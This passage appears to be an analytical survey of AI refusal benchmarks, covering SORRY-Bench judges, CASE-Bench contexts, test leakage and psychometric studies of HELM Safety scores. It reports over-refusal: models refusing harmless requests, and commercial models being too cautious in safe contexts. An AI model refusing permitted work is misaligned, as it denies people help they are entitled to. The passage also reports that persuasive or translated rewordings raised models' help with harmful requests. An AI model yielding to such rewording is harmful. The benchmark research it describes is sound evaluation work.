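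| Other languages | 5 | −4 to +2 | −58 to +7 | −58 to +60 |

Xie and colleagues summarize the effect of persuasion as an increase of 5 to 66 points, a slightly narrower range than in their detailed results. The smallest increases came from models that already helped with most base prompts, so their scores had little room to rise.

Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. Persuasive prompts sometimes led models to write lists that looked helpful but didn't do what the user had asked, and the judge can misclassify these lists as fulfillment. But on responses that people had labeled, the judge misclassified only about 9% of refusals as fulfillment. It would have to be wrong far more often on persuasive prompts to account for GPT-4o's increase of more than 50 points.

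Encoding usually lowers the fulfillment rate, often to almost zero, because the models can't decode the request. They tend to produce nonsense, which SORRY-Bench counts as refusal. This shouldn't count as safety, because a model that can't decode Morse code would fail just as badly on a request for a cake recipe, and it may start to help with the harmful request once it learns the code. GPT-4o, one of the most capable of the eight models, helped 12 to 16 points more often under two of the encodings. An evaluator could separate refusal from failure to decode by giving nonsense its own label, or by first checking whether the model can handle harmless requests in the same encoding.

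Translating the prompts causes a similar problem. In three Indian languages with relatively little training text, the fulfillment rates of three older models dropped by 20 to 58 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemma and two Llama 3 models understood these languages better, and their rates rose by about 20 to 60 points. Averaging over all the mutations would therefore reward some models for poor language skills.

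Ordinary writing styles also affect how much models help. All eight models helped more when the request used technical terms, by 8 to 19 points. Six of the eight helped less when the request was phrased as a question, by 1 to 13 points. The base prompts are plain instructions, so a score from them alone may not hold for other phrasing.

The mutations are the same 440 requests in other forms, so they aren't new test material for a model that has trained on the base prompts.

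### A judge trained and tested on the same prompts

To build a judge, six of the authors labeled 7,040 responses by hand. They labeled 16 for each prompt, eight to the base version and eight to mutated versions. About 30% of the responses fulfilled the request. They used 2,640 of the labels to fine-tune judges and the other 4,400 to test them.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

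κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the judge and the human agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values below are multiplied by 100, as in the paper. Pairs of human labelers averaged 90.5 on a shared set of 100 responses.

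| Judge | Kappa | Refusals labeled correctly | Fulfillments labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 83.8 | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 81.0 | 91.1% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B, not fine-tuned | 53.9 | 97.5% | 49.3% |
| HarmBench's judge | 52.5 | 97.2% | 48.5% |

Xie and colleagues chose the fine-tuned Mistral 7B because it was nearly as accurate as the best judge and took 11 seconds to label a full set of responses, compared with 112 for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 260 for GPT-4o.

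The gap between 81.0 and 52.5 is larger than the gap in plain agreement. With this dataset's mix of labels, the fine-tuned Mistral agrees with humans on about 92% of responses and HarmBench's judge on about 82%. But most of the HarmBench judge's errors are missed fulfillments, and it misses about half of all fulfillments. If a model fulfilled 30% of the prompts, these average error rates imply that HarmBench's judge would give it a fulfillment rate of about 17% and the fine-tuned Mistral about 34%. These estimates are rough because the error rates vary with the model being judged. For example, the fine-tuned Mistral gave Claude 2.1 a fulfillment rate of 5%, which would be nearly impossible if it mislabeled 9% of every model's refusals.

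The comparison also favors the fine-tuned Mistral because its training and test labels cover different responses to the same 440 prompts. It was trained on six labeled responses to each prompt, while HarmBench's judge was trained on none of SORRY-Bench's labels. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call the poor results of outside judges "foreseeable".

This overlap matters little to anyone choosing a judge for SORRY-Bench, because the judge will only label responses to these prompts. But a kappa of 81.0 doesn't show how well the judge would do on new prompts, and the 28.5-point gap doesn't show that it is better in general. HarmBench's figure of 93.2% agreement has the same weakness. The researchers could have measured how much familiarity helps by training the judge on some of the categories and testing it on the rest.

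Some evidence suggests that familiarity with the prompts helps little, at least for a strong judge. When the researchers showed GPT-4o six labeled responses to the prompt it was judging, its kappa rose only from 78.9 to 79.6. Fine-tuning raised Mistral 7B's kappa by 27 points, but part of that gain came from learning to do the task at all, since small models often refused to judge harmful material. GPT-4o without examples is a fairer comparison for the fine-tuned Mistral than HarmBench's judge is, and its kappa is within about two points of Mistral's.

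The main text says the fine-tuning data is the training split of the labels, but an appendix calls it the "test split". Training on the test labels would make the results meaningless. The appendix is probably wrong, because it also mentions six example responses per prompt for GPT-4o, which matches the training split, while the test split has ten.

According to the model card for the SORRY-Bench (2024) judge, it is meant only for SORRY-Bench, because it was trained only on responses to SORRY-Bench's prompts. This makes it harder to replace leaked prompts. Anyone who writes new ones for a hidden test set would also have to recheck the judge's accuracy against new human labels.

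### Results for 56 models

The 2025 paper covers 56 models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Their fulfillment rates ranged from about 5% for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to just over 90% for the first Mistral 7B Instruct, and 27 fell between 20% and 50%. The Stanford AIMS Lab database now marks SORRY-Bench as saturated, which usually means a test no longer separates the leading models. The responses in the database's SORRY-Bench entry are the 7,200 that the researchers labeled for the 2024 version, so they don't show how current models perform.

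Some differences between models came from their developers' policies. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo of November 2023 helped with 11% of the prompts and the newer GPT-4o with 30%, although OpenAI had put more work into GPT-4o's safety. Xie and colleagues attribute the rise to OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document from May 2024 on how its models should behave. It permits discussion of adult topics but not erotica. GPT-4o helped with most requests for advice on adult topics and refused all ten requests for sexually explicit content.

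Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all 50 prompts in the five advice categories, including requests for legal advice that most other models answered. Those categories account for 11.4 percentage points of the total score. Two models that behave identically on the other prompts could differ by that much because one developer allows such advice and the other doesn't. For a model that answers 30% of the prompts, 38% of the test would have to leak into the training data to change the score as much. A policy change can therefore easily hide the effect of a leak or be mistaken for one.

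Test settings can also affect scores more than a leak does. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 22% to 9% with a system prompt that stressed safety (a system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request). A prompt formatting error raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 14% to 44%.

The paper also includes R2D2, the defense that HarmBench's developers trained. It complied with 36% of SORRY-Bench's prompts, compared with 87.5% for Zephyr 7B. Much of its training therefore carried over to a test it wasn't designed for. But GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Vicuna 13B all did worse than R2D2 on HarmBench (18% to 21%, against 14%) and better on SORRY-Bench (29% to 33%, against 36%). One would expect this if R2D2 had improved most on requests like HarmBench's. The evidence is weak, because the two benchmarks differ in topics, judges and settings, and Xie and colleagues warn against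 comparing their scores directly. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a larger mismatch in the other direction, with 33% on HarmBench and 11% on SORRY-Bench.

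## CASE-Bench, which reuses SORRY-Bench's prompts

CASE-Bench tests whether language models agree with people about which requests are safe when both know the setting. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built it from the 450 base prompts in SORRY-Bench's first version, placing each prompt in a harmless setting and a harmful one. Training a model on all of CASE-Bench therefore also trains it on those SORRY-Bench prompts.

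Sun and colleagues object that safety tests often score only whether a model refuses a request presented without context. The same request can be acceptable in one setting and harmful in another, so such tests can lead developers to build models that refuse people with good reasons to ask. SORRY-Bench is one such test, because it counts any substantial help as fulfillment, regardless of who is asking.

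### Describing a context

CASE-Bench bases its contexts on Contextual Integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. *PrivaCI-Bench*, which tests models on privacy law, concludes from the theory that an evaluation should cover the whole social context, not just the information itself.

In its standard form, the theory describes an exchange of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared). For example, a laboratory may send a patient's blood test results to their doctor in confidence. If it sent the same results to the patient's employer on the same terms, only the recipient would change, but most people would object.

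Sun and colleagues apply this to requests made to a chatbot. Their data files store each context with a named field for each parameter used, and their lay summary describes the context as "who is asking and why". In an invented example, someone asks how to contest an eviction. In one context, a law student is practicing on a fictional case and a tutor will check the answer. In the other, a tenant has a hearing the next morning and is using a service that passes off chatbot answers as a lawyer's advice. The request is the same, but the tenant could lose their home if the answer is wrong.

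The two contexts for a prompt differ in several parameters here, so the ratings can show that context mattered but not which parameter made the difference.

### How many raters each item needs

CASE-Bench pairs each of 450 prompts with two contexts, making 900 items. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's database, about 21 crowd workers rated each item as safe or unsafe, for a total of roughly 18,900 ratings. The data files include every individual rating, the share of raters who chose "safe", and whether Sun and colleagues intended the context to be safe. The database uses the majority rating as the correct answer, even if it differs from the intended label.

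Many earlier studies took a majority vote among a few annotators. Sun and colleagues instead set the number with a power analysis, which works out how many observations a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For two groups of raters, a common approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of raters per context, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares who would call the request safe in each context. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 70% would choose "safe" in one context and 30% in the other, n is 21. These shares are made up for illustration and are not the researchers' own inputs, although they happen to give the same number. For shares of 60% and 40%, n would be about 95, so 21 raters can reliably detect a large shift on a single prompt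 but not a modest one.

Five raters would do much worse. Even if the majority reversed, with four of five choosing "safe" in one context and one of five in the other, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a fifth of the time.

More raters also make the majority label more reliable. If 60% of all potential raters would call an item safe, a panel of five has a 32% chance of returning "unsafe", while a panel of 21 has a 17% chance. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology found three to five raters per example too few and recommended at least ten. CASE-Bench has about twice that minimum, but its majority labels remain uncertain for items on which raters were almost evenly split.

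### How much context changed people's minds

Sun and colleagues found that context had a substantial effect on human judgments (p < 0.0001). The p-value alone is little guide to the size of the effect. With about 9,450 ratings for each type of context, a difference of three percentage points would be enough to produce a p-value that low if the ratings were independent. Ratings of the same prompt aren't independent, so the difference needed is probably larger, but it could still be small.

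The categories left out of a later benchmark give a better idea of how widely context affects human ratings. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) presents CarryOnBench, which reuses CASE-Bench's prompts in longer conversations where simulated users clarify what they want. Its developers left out three of the 45 categories (evading law enforcement, explicit but non-sexual content, and promoting social stereotypes) because human ratings there did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe contexts. They also dropped child-related crimes, which CASE-Bench labels unsafe in every context as a matter of policy.

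Context presumably mattered in the other 41 categories. It may also have mattered in the three exceptions, since each category has only about 210 ratings per type of context and a shift of several points could go undetected. Raters might object to material that promotes a stereotype no matter who asks for it, but the contexts may also have been poorly chosen, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

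### Asking a model for its verdict

Sun and colleagues asked models to judge the same items in three ways. The first was a direct verdict, safe or unsafe. The second was a score from 1 to 10, which the database converts into a verdict with a cutoff of 5.5. The third used the probability the model assigned to a verdict, with a cutoff of 0.5.

Scores and probabilities can show uncertainty that a verdict leaves out. If a panel splits 11 to 10 on whether a request is safe, a model that gives it a 55% chance of being safe is closer to the panel's view than one that gives it 99%, but both get the same mark for accuracy. The project's code therefore also computes correlation and cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

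Stanford AIMS Lab lists accuracies for seven models from 2023 and 2024, measured as agreement with the human majority.

| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 83.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 70B) | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% |

A model that ignored the context would give the same verdict on both items for a prompt. When people gave the two items opposite labels, it would get exactly one right, so its accuracy could be at most 1 − d/2, where d is the share of prompts with opposite labels. If d were 80%, for example, the maximum would be 60%. So unless people's labels for the two items rarely differed, all seven models made considerable use of the context.

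Sun and colleagues report that the most notable mismatches came from commercial models in safe contexts, where the models tended to be too cautious although people saw no problem with answering. GPT-4o's last place fits this, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also commercial and came first, so the problem doesn't affect all commercial models equally. The database's averages combine safe and unsafe contexts, so they can't show whether GPT-4o's errors were mostly in the safe ones.

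### A verdict is not a response

CASE-Bench's data files contain prompts, contexts and human ratings, but no model responses for people to rate. The results in Stanford AIMS Lab's database are also verdicts on requests. They measure whether a model agrees with people about a request, not whether it would refuse or help. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench instead score the model's response and don't ask the model to judge the request.

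A high CASE-Bench score doesn't imply a low fulfillment rate, because a model can recognize that a request is unsafe and still fulfill it. Dolphin is a version of Llama 3 whose developer filtered refusals out of the fine-tuning data to make it more compliant. It still agreed with the human majority on 80.3% of the items, slightly more often than GPT-4o, so it had evidently kept much of its ability to recognize unsafe requests.

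A correct "safe" verdict on a request also doesn't ensure that the answer will be safe. *Safe for Whom? Rethinking How We Evaluate the Safety of LLMs for Real Users* tested financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for users of varying vulnerability. Evaluators who didn't know the user's circumstances rated the same responses as significantly safer than evaluators who did. Context therefore matters for judging responses as well as requests, but CASE-Bench's ratings cover only requests.

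A model can score well on SORRY-Bench by refusing anything that looks like a test prompt, because refusal is always correct. That strategy fails on every CASE-Bench item with a safe context. But a model could still get most CASE-Bench items right from the context alone if safe contexts tend to mention supervision or training and unsafe ones tend to mention revenge. Evaluators could check for this by hiding the prompt and measuring how accurate the model's verdicts remain.

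### Every base prompt under another name

CASE-Bench stores the original prompt in a separate field, so training on the full dataset includes all 450 base prompts from SORRY-Bench's first version. The leaked share q in the first section's formula, S = (1 − q)U + qL, is then 1, so the score S equals L, the fulfillment rate on leaked prompts, and deleting those prompts would leave none to test on.

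A developer who checks a list of training datasets for the name "SORRY-Bench" would miss prompts that were reused in CASE-Bench. Sun and colleagues planned to share their data only with people who already had permission to use SORRY-Bench, so anyone who got it from them would know about the connection. People who get the data elsewhere could miss it more easily. Stanford AIMS Lab's entry names SORRY-Bench as the source but gives CASE-Bench's license as "unknown". CarryOnBench reuses many of the same prompts under a third name. If it kept all ten prompts in each of its 41 categories, it contains 410 of the original 450.

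CASE-Bench could include all 440 prompts in the current version of SORRY-Bench, which dropped the ten prompts about impersonation. This assumes that neither team edited any of the other prompts, which only comparing the texts can confirm. The same is true of the 450-prompt pool in *REACT*. CarryOnBench can share at most 400 of the 440 prompts, not 410, because it still has the impersonation category.

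Much less of HarmBench should leak this way. Xie and colleagues found that only 26 prompts in the 440-prompt version of SORRY-Bench were identical to ones in any of the older datasets. Even if all 26 came from HarmBench's test set, they would make up 8% of its 320 text behaviors. Reworded prompts and the ten prompts about impersonation could raise that share.

### The labels decide which way the score moves

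No published study appears to have trained a model on CASE-Bench and then tested it on SORRY-Bench or HarmBench, so the analysis below is an inference from how the datasets are built.

The effect on test scores also depends on how a developer uses the labels. CASE-Bench supplies verdicts but not responses, so a developer who wants to train a chatbot has to add a refusal for each unsafe item and a helpful answer for each safe one. Training a model only to output "safe" or "unsafe" would expose it to the same prompts without showing it how to respond to them, and the effect on its fulfillment rate would be harder to predict.

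In the first section's examples, L was zero because leaked prompts always came with refusals. With CASE-Bench, L can be higher than U, the rate on unseen prompts, in which case the leak makes the model look less safe. The table shows the expected direction of the change for a model that starts with a 30% fulfillment rate on SORRY-Bench, where prompts come without context.

| Training items | What they teach about a base prompt | SORRY-Bench fulfillment rate |
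|---|---|---|
| Unsafe contexts only | Refuse it | Falls toward 0% |
| Safe contexts only | Answer it | Rises toward 100% |
| Both, with the contexts | Answer or refuse according to the context | May rise or fall |
| Both, without the contexts | Both answer it and refuse it | Moves toward about 50% |

If the training set uses only CASE-Bench's unsafe contexts, all 450 examples end in a refusal. The model might learn to weigh the context, but refusing these prompts in any context would fit the data equally well. Its SORRY-Bench results would then improve greatly, partly or entirely because it had trained on the prompts. CASE-Bench's safe items could expose the problem, but only if someone tests how the model responds to them and not just whether it judges them safe. The closest measured case is PsychoSafe, which Barmina and colleagues trained only on refusals, though without using CASE-Bench.

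A developer trying to reduce over-refusal might do the opposite and train only on the safe items. *FalseReject* (2025) describes a related method, in which the model answers the harmless reading of an ambiguous request and warns about the harmful one. SORRY-Bench's judge should count such an answer as fulfillment if it substantially helps with the request, even if it includes warnings. A model could therefore become more useful in harmless settings while its SORRY-Bench score gets worse.

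**Both, with the contexts.** Now the prompt alone no longer determines the right response, and the model has to use the context. (Child-related crimes are an exception, because both items call for refusal.) SORRY-Bench then presents the prompt with no context at all, a situation that the training data never covered. The result depends on what the model assumes about the missing context. As a simple model, let w be the weight it gives to the safe reading, and let A and B be its fulfillment rates in safe and unsafe contexts:

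S = wA + (1 − w)B

If training has brought A to 95% and B to 5%, the score is 14% with a weight of 0.1 and 50% with a weight of 0.5. It stays at 30% when w is about 0.28. The same training could therefore make a model look twice as safe or much less safe, depending on a default that nobody chose.

The direction of the distortion may also differ between SORRY-Bench's base prompts and its linguistic mutations. Safe-context items and many of the persuasion mutations both pair a request with a reason to answer it. A model that has learned to accept stated reasons may help more often with those mutations even if it refuses the plain prompts. CASE-Bench presents its contexts as facts, but a chatbot usually has only the user's word for them.

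**Both, without the contexts.** A developer might strip the contexts to fit a standard format of prompts and responses. Most prompts would then appear twice, once with an answer and once with a refusal. If p is the probability that the model answers, training on the pair minimizes

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = ½. A model that fits the data perfectly would answer about half the time. With the ten prompts about child-related crimes always refused, the expected rate is 220/450, or 49%, assuming that people's labels match the intended ones everywhere else. This would raise the score of a model that began at 30% but lower that of Mistral 7B v0.2, which began at 67%. An evaluator who records only the most likely response could get a very different figure, because small differences between prompts would then tip each one fully toward an answer or a refusal.

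Routine data cleaning could change the outcome again, because many pipelines remove repeated prompts and keep only the first copy. If the file lists each safe item before its unsafe partner, only the helpful answers remain, and the model learns to help with nearly every prompt in SORRY-Bench. It learns to refuse those prompts if the unsafe items come first.

Opposing effects can also cancel out. A model that learned to answer 135 of the 450 prompts and refuse the other 315 would score 30%, the same as before training, even though all 450 prompts were in its training data. An unchanged score is therefore not evidence that the test was kept out of the training data.

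### Keeping both versions of a prompt together

Researchers who want to use CASE-Bench for both training and testing have to split it by prompt, not by item. If they put a random 80% of the 900 items in the training set, about 80% of the test items will share a prompt with a training item. The two items usually have opposite labels, so a model that remembers the prompt's label from training and ignores the context will often be wrong, and this leakage could even lower its CASE-Bench score.

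The split also has to match any split of SORRY-Bench. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) trained models on part of SORRY-Bench and used the remaining 180 prompts for evaluation. That keeps the exact test prompts out of training, but adding CASE-Bench to the training data would put them all back in.

To measure the leak directly, researchers could train a model on both contexts for 225 of the base prompts, then test it on all 450 without any context. A difference in scores between the two halves would show the effect of training on particular prompts, while a change in both would reflect what the model had learned more generally. Researchers would also need a second model trained on a similar amount of unrelated data, because Fraser and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can raise the fulfillment rate on its own. Fraser and colleagues repeated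 each training run with five random seeds, and a study of CASE-Bench would need similar repetition to distinguish a modest leak from variation between runs.

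## What the scores measure, tested on HELM Safety data

People usually read a refusal score as a measure of one stable trait, the model's tendency to decline harmful requests. If so, models that do well on one refusal test should do well on others, and repeating a test should give about the same score. Several studies from 2026 check this with methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities and personalities. Their results matter for leakage because a score can be misleading in much the same way even when the training data contains no test prompts.

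### The data and the pass mark

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard from Stanford University that combines five benchmarks into one safety score. Four of them contain harmful requests that a model should decline: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful prompts from XSTest. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single trait underlies these scores. They used HELM's results for 81 models, the newest from November 2025.

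HELM's two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each score every response on a five-point scale, and HELM averages the two scores. Stewart and colleagues needed a pass or fail, so they counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top score. A response that one judge marks slightly lower therefore fails, even if it gives the user little help, so a pass rate of 67% in this audit doesn't mean that models helped with 33% of the requests. SORRY-Bench is more lenient and counts a response as a refusal unless it substantially helps the user.

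Almost every model passed almost every item on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the XSTest prompts, where average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. These tests are saturated for this pool of models, though they might still separate weaker ones. HarmBench had an average pass rate of 67% and was the only one of the four with enough variation to analyze item by item.

HELM's version of HarmBench has 400 items, which is also the total number of text behaviors in HarmBench's validation and test sets. If HELM uses both sets, a fifth of its items come from the validation set, which developers may tune on without breaking HarmBench's rule. Converting the scores to pass or fail removed two items from the audit, leaving 199 standard, 99 contextual and 100 copyright items.

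### Whether one trait is enough

The audit's data form a table of 81 models by 398 items, with a pass or fail in each cell. Item response theory, a standard tool in psychometrics, explains such a table with a formula for the chance that a model passes an item:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If a = 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, its chance is 73%.

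This version of the formula gives each model one ability. A multidimensional version gives it several, such as one for standard requests and another for copyright. Both versions allow items to differ in difficulty, so models failing more contextual items than standard ones isn't evidence of a second ability. Better evidence would be models ranking differently by type of item, with one ahead on standard items and another ahead on copyright items.

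Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the cells, fitted each version to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden results. They did this five times. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the actual result. Lower scores are better, and predicting a 67% chance of passing for every cell would score about 0.63. The last column below shows each log-loss converted back into a probability (the geometric mean of p).

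| Abilities per model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the true result |
|---|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven: one for each HarmBench topic | 0.255 | 77% |

Three abilities predicted better than one in all five rounds. The researchers prefer three abilities over seven because the formula is simpler and predicts almost as well. When the groupings were found by computer, two to ten abilities worked about equally well. The data show that one ability is too few, but not how many there are.

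The models' standard and contextual abilities had a correlation of 0.79. Copyright had lower correlations with the other two, at 0.45 and 0.60, which makes sense because copyright results depend partly on what a model has memorized.

Much of the evidence against a single trait comes from those copyright items. Without them, separating standard from contextual items improved the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual result from about 75% to 76%. The improvement appeared in all five rounds, so it probably isn't luck, but it may be overstated. On the full data, the one-ability formula used in this comparison scored 0.470, worse than the 0.330 of a simpler formula that treats all items as equally sharp, so a better one-ability formula might reduce some of the difference.

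Mixing the item types still makes the overall score hard to interpret. Suppose model A passes 90% of the standard items, 70% of the contextual ones and 20% of the copyright ones, while model B passes 60%, 60% and 90%. Both have an overall pass rate of about 67%, but A is much better at refusing direct requests for help with a crime.

Evidence from another test favors a single trait. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on harmful prompts in ten languages, using several sampling settings, for 61 configurations in all. On the MultiJail benchmark, the main pattern in the results accounted for over seven times as much variation as the next one, and they required a ratio of at least three to treat a test as measuring one trait. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline.

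The two studies' findings can both be true, because a strong general tendency to refuse can exist alongside smaller differences between kinds of request. The correlation of 0.79 between standard and contextual items suggests this pattern. Many of the 61 configurations were also the same model with different settings, so they provide less independent evidence than 61 separate models would.

### Whether the developer matters

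If HarmBench measured only the tendency to refuse, two models with the same tendency would have the same chance of passing each item, regardless of who built them. An item that breaks this pattern shows differential item functioning. Exam boards use the same idea to look for questions that are harder for one group of students than for another group of equal ability.

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by ability. For each item, they checked whether one developer's models passed more often than the other's within the same band. Because some of the 398 items would differ by chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer effect and set the threshold for flagging an item so that only 5% of these sets would produce any false alarms.

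Thirteen items exceeded the threshold, and a second statistical method flagged 17. When the researchers matched models separately on their standard, contextual and copyright abilities, the counts fell to one and two, respectively. For example, models A and B above have the same total, but A passes more standard items, so matching on the total makes those items look biased toward A's developer. Matching on standard ability removes this apparent bias.

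The researchers don't treat this explanation as proven, because the narrower ability estimates come from the same items and could absorb real differences between developers. A few cybercrime items also stayed flagged when the researchers matched models by topic. They found no flagged items when they compared closed models, which had an average pass rate of 78%, with open-weight models, which averaged 51%. The test flags individual items that don't fit a model's overall ability, so a large gap in ability alone doesn't trigger it.

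The test could also flag items because of leakage if one developer had trained on part of HarmBench. But if a developer had trained on all of it, the models' estimated ability would rise along with their results on every item, and the test might miss the leak.

Stewart and colleagues limit their conclusion to HELM's version of HarmBench and these 81 models. The models weren't a random sample, and models from the same developer share much of their training, which may have inflated the number of flagged items. A less strict pass mark might also have changed the results. The researchers didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own scoring. This omission matters most for copyright items, which HarmBench checks with a text-matching program instead of a language model.

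### How refusal tests relate to other tests

Researchers can also compare one benchmark with another. Tests of the same thing should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different things should give less similar ones (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for both patterns in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks as saturated and four because formatting problems distorted the results. They ranked the models on each of the other 48 and calculated how closely the rankings matched, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

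Scores on different refusal benchmarks were often only weakly correlated, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Test format was part of the reason. A multiple-choice refusal test ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-form answers. Across tests of refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject.

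HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree much more closely. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the two tests' ability scores for 134 models. Some of this agreement may come from their similar format, since both collect free-form responses to blunt requests. AdvBench's influence on both tests doesn't seem enough to explain the agreement, because AdvBench itself fell into a different group in the same analysis.

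Agreement between two tests doesn't show that they measure good judgment. Scores on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found a weaker trade-off, with an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. The correlation was −0.51 for models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for newer ones, so the trade-off may be fading.

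The studies differ on whether refusal and over-refusal are separate traits. Desai and colleagues predicted models' responses to both kinds of test much better with a separate ability for each than with a single ability. But their one-ability formula assumes that a higher ability helps on both tests, so it can't represent one trait that helps on refusal and hurts on over-refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes such a trait, with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. It calls this trait refusal strictness, which probably describes what a HarmBench score measures better than "safety" does.

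Benchmarks can rank models similarly overall but differently on particular topics. In an exploratory analysis, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared model rankings within each category of harm. The evidence that benchmarks measured the same thing was strongest for fraud and deception, where their rankings had an average correlation of 0.84.

### Is SORRY-Bench saturated?

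The Stanford AIMS Lab, whose database marks SORRY-Bench as saturated, analyzed the benchmark's 7,200 human-labeled responses item by item. Eight of the 31 models got the same result on every item, so the analysis couldn't place them on its ability scale. If a model passes every item, its ability could be just above the hardest item or far above it. The reverse is true for a model that fails every item.

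These eight models are weak evidence of saturation. Even the most cautious model in SORRY-Bench's published results helped with about 5% of the prompts, so a model whose labeled responses are all refusals probably has only a small number of them. A model that helps with 5% of prompts would refuse 20 randomly chosen prompts in a row about 36% of the time.

Desai and colleagues, however, found that SORRY-Bench, HarmBench and XSTest's harmful prompts were not saturated for their own pool of models, although the XSTest prompts were saturated on HELM. They counted a benchmark as saturated if the best model led the median one by less than 5% of the possible score range. Their pool included many small models, the smallest with half a billion parameters. Saturation therefore depends on which models are compared, and a test that can't rank the best commercial models may still be useful for small open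 ones.

### Different scores from the same training

A stable trait shouldn't change much when a developer repeats the same training. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of 14,624 ordinary questions and answers. They ran each combination with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested 150 versions on SORRY-Bench, including those from a follow-up experiment.

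The widest gap, described earlier, was between fulfillment rates of 73% and 82%, a difference of about 40 of the 440 prompts. It came from two versions of the Llama model that had made four passes through the same data and differed only in their seeds. For a leak to lower the score of a model with a true rate of 82% by as much, about 48 prompts would have to enter its training data, and the model would have to refuse all of them. Anyone comparing a model trained on test prompts with one that wasn't could easily mistake this variation between seeds for a leak, or miss a real leak because of it.

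Scores also varied when the researchers retested the same saved model with some randomness in its responses. One model refused a request for hate speech in one run and fulfilled it in another.

The follow-up experiment replaced the human-written answers in the training data with answers the Llama model had generated itself. The fulfillment rate then rose much less, so most of the original increase seems to have come from the new material rather than from fine-tuning itself. In a leakage experiment, a comparison model trained only on its own output would therefore show too little of the change that ordinary training causes.

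The conclusion can also depend on the benchmark, which repeating runs doesn't fix. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench's prompts but more harmful on prompts from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. The same judge scored both sets, so the choice of prompts reversed the result.

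### Why a test needs harmless prompts

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a refusal test. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading such scores can be. They gave four small models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain text and then in an unusual text format. The table shows how often each model refused.

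| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Unusual, harmful | Unusual, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

In the unusual format, all four models refused close to 100% of harmful requests. Llama looks safest on those requests alone, but it refused harmless requests just as often, so it no longer distinguished between the two kinds. Qwen still distinguished them clearly. The researchers caution that, with every model so close to 100% on harmful requests, they can't tell whether the models had really become alike or had just reached the top of the scale.

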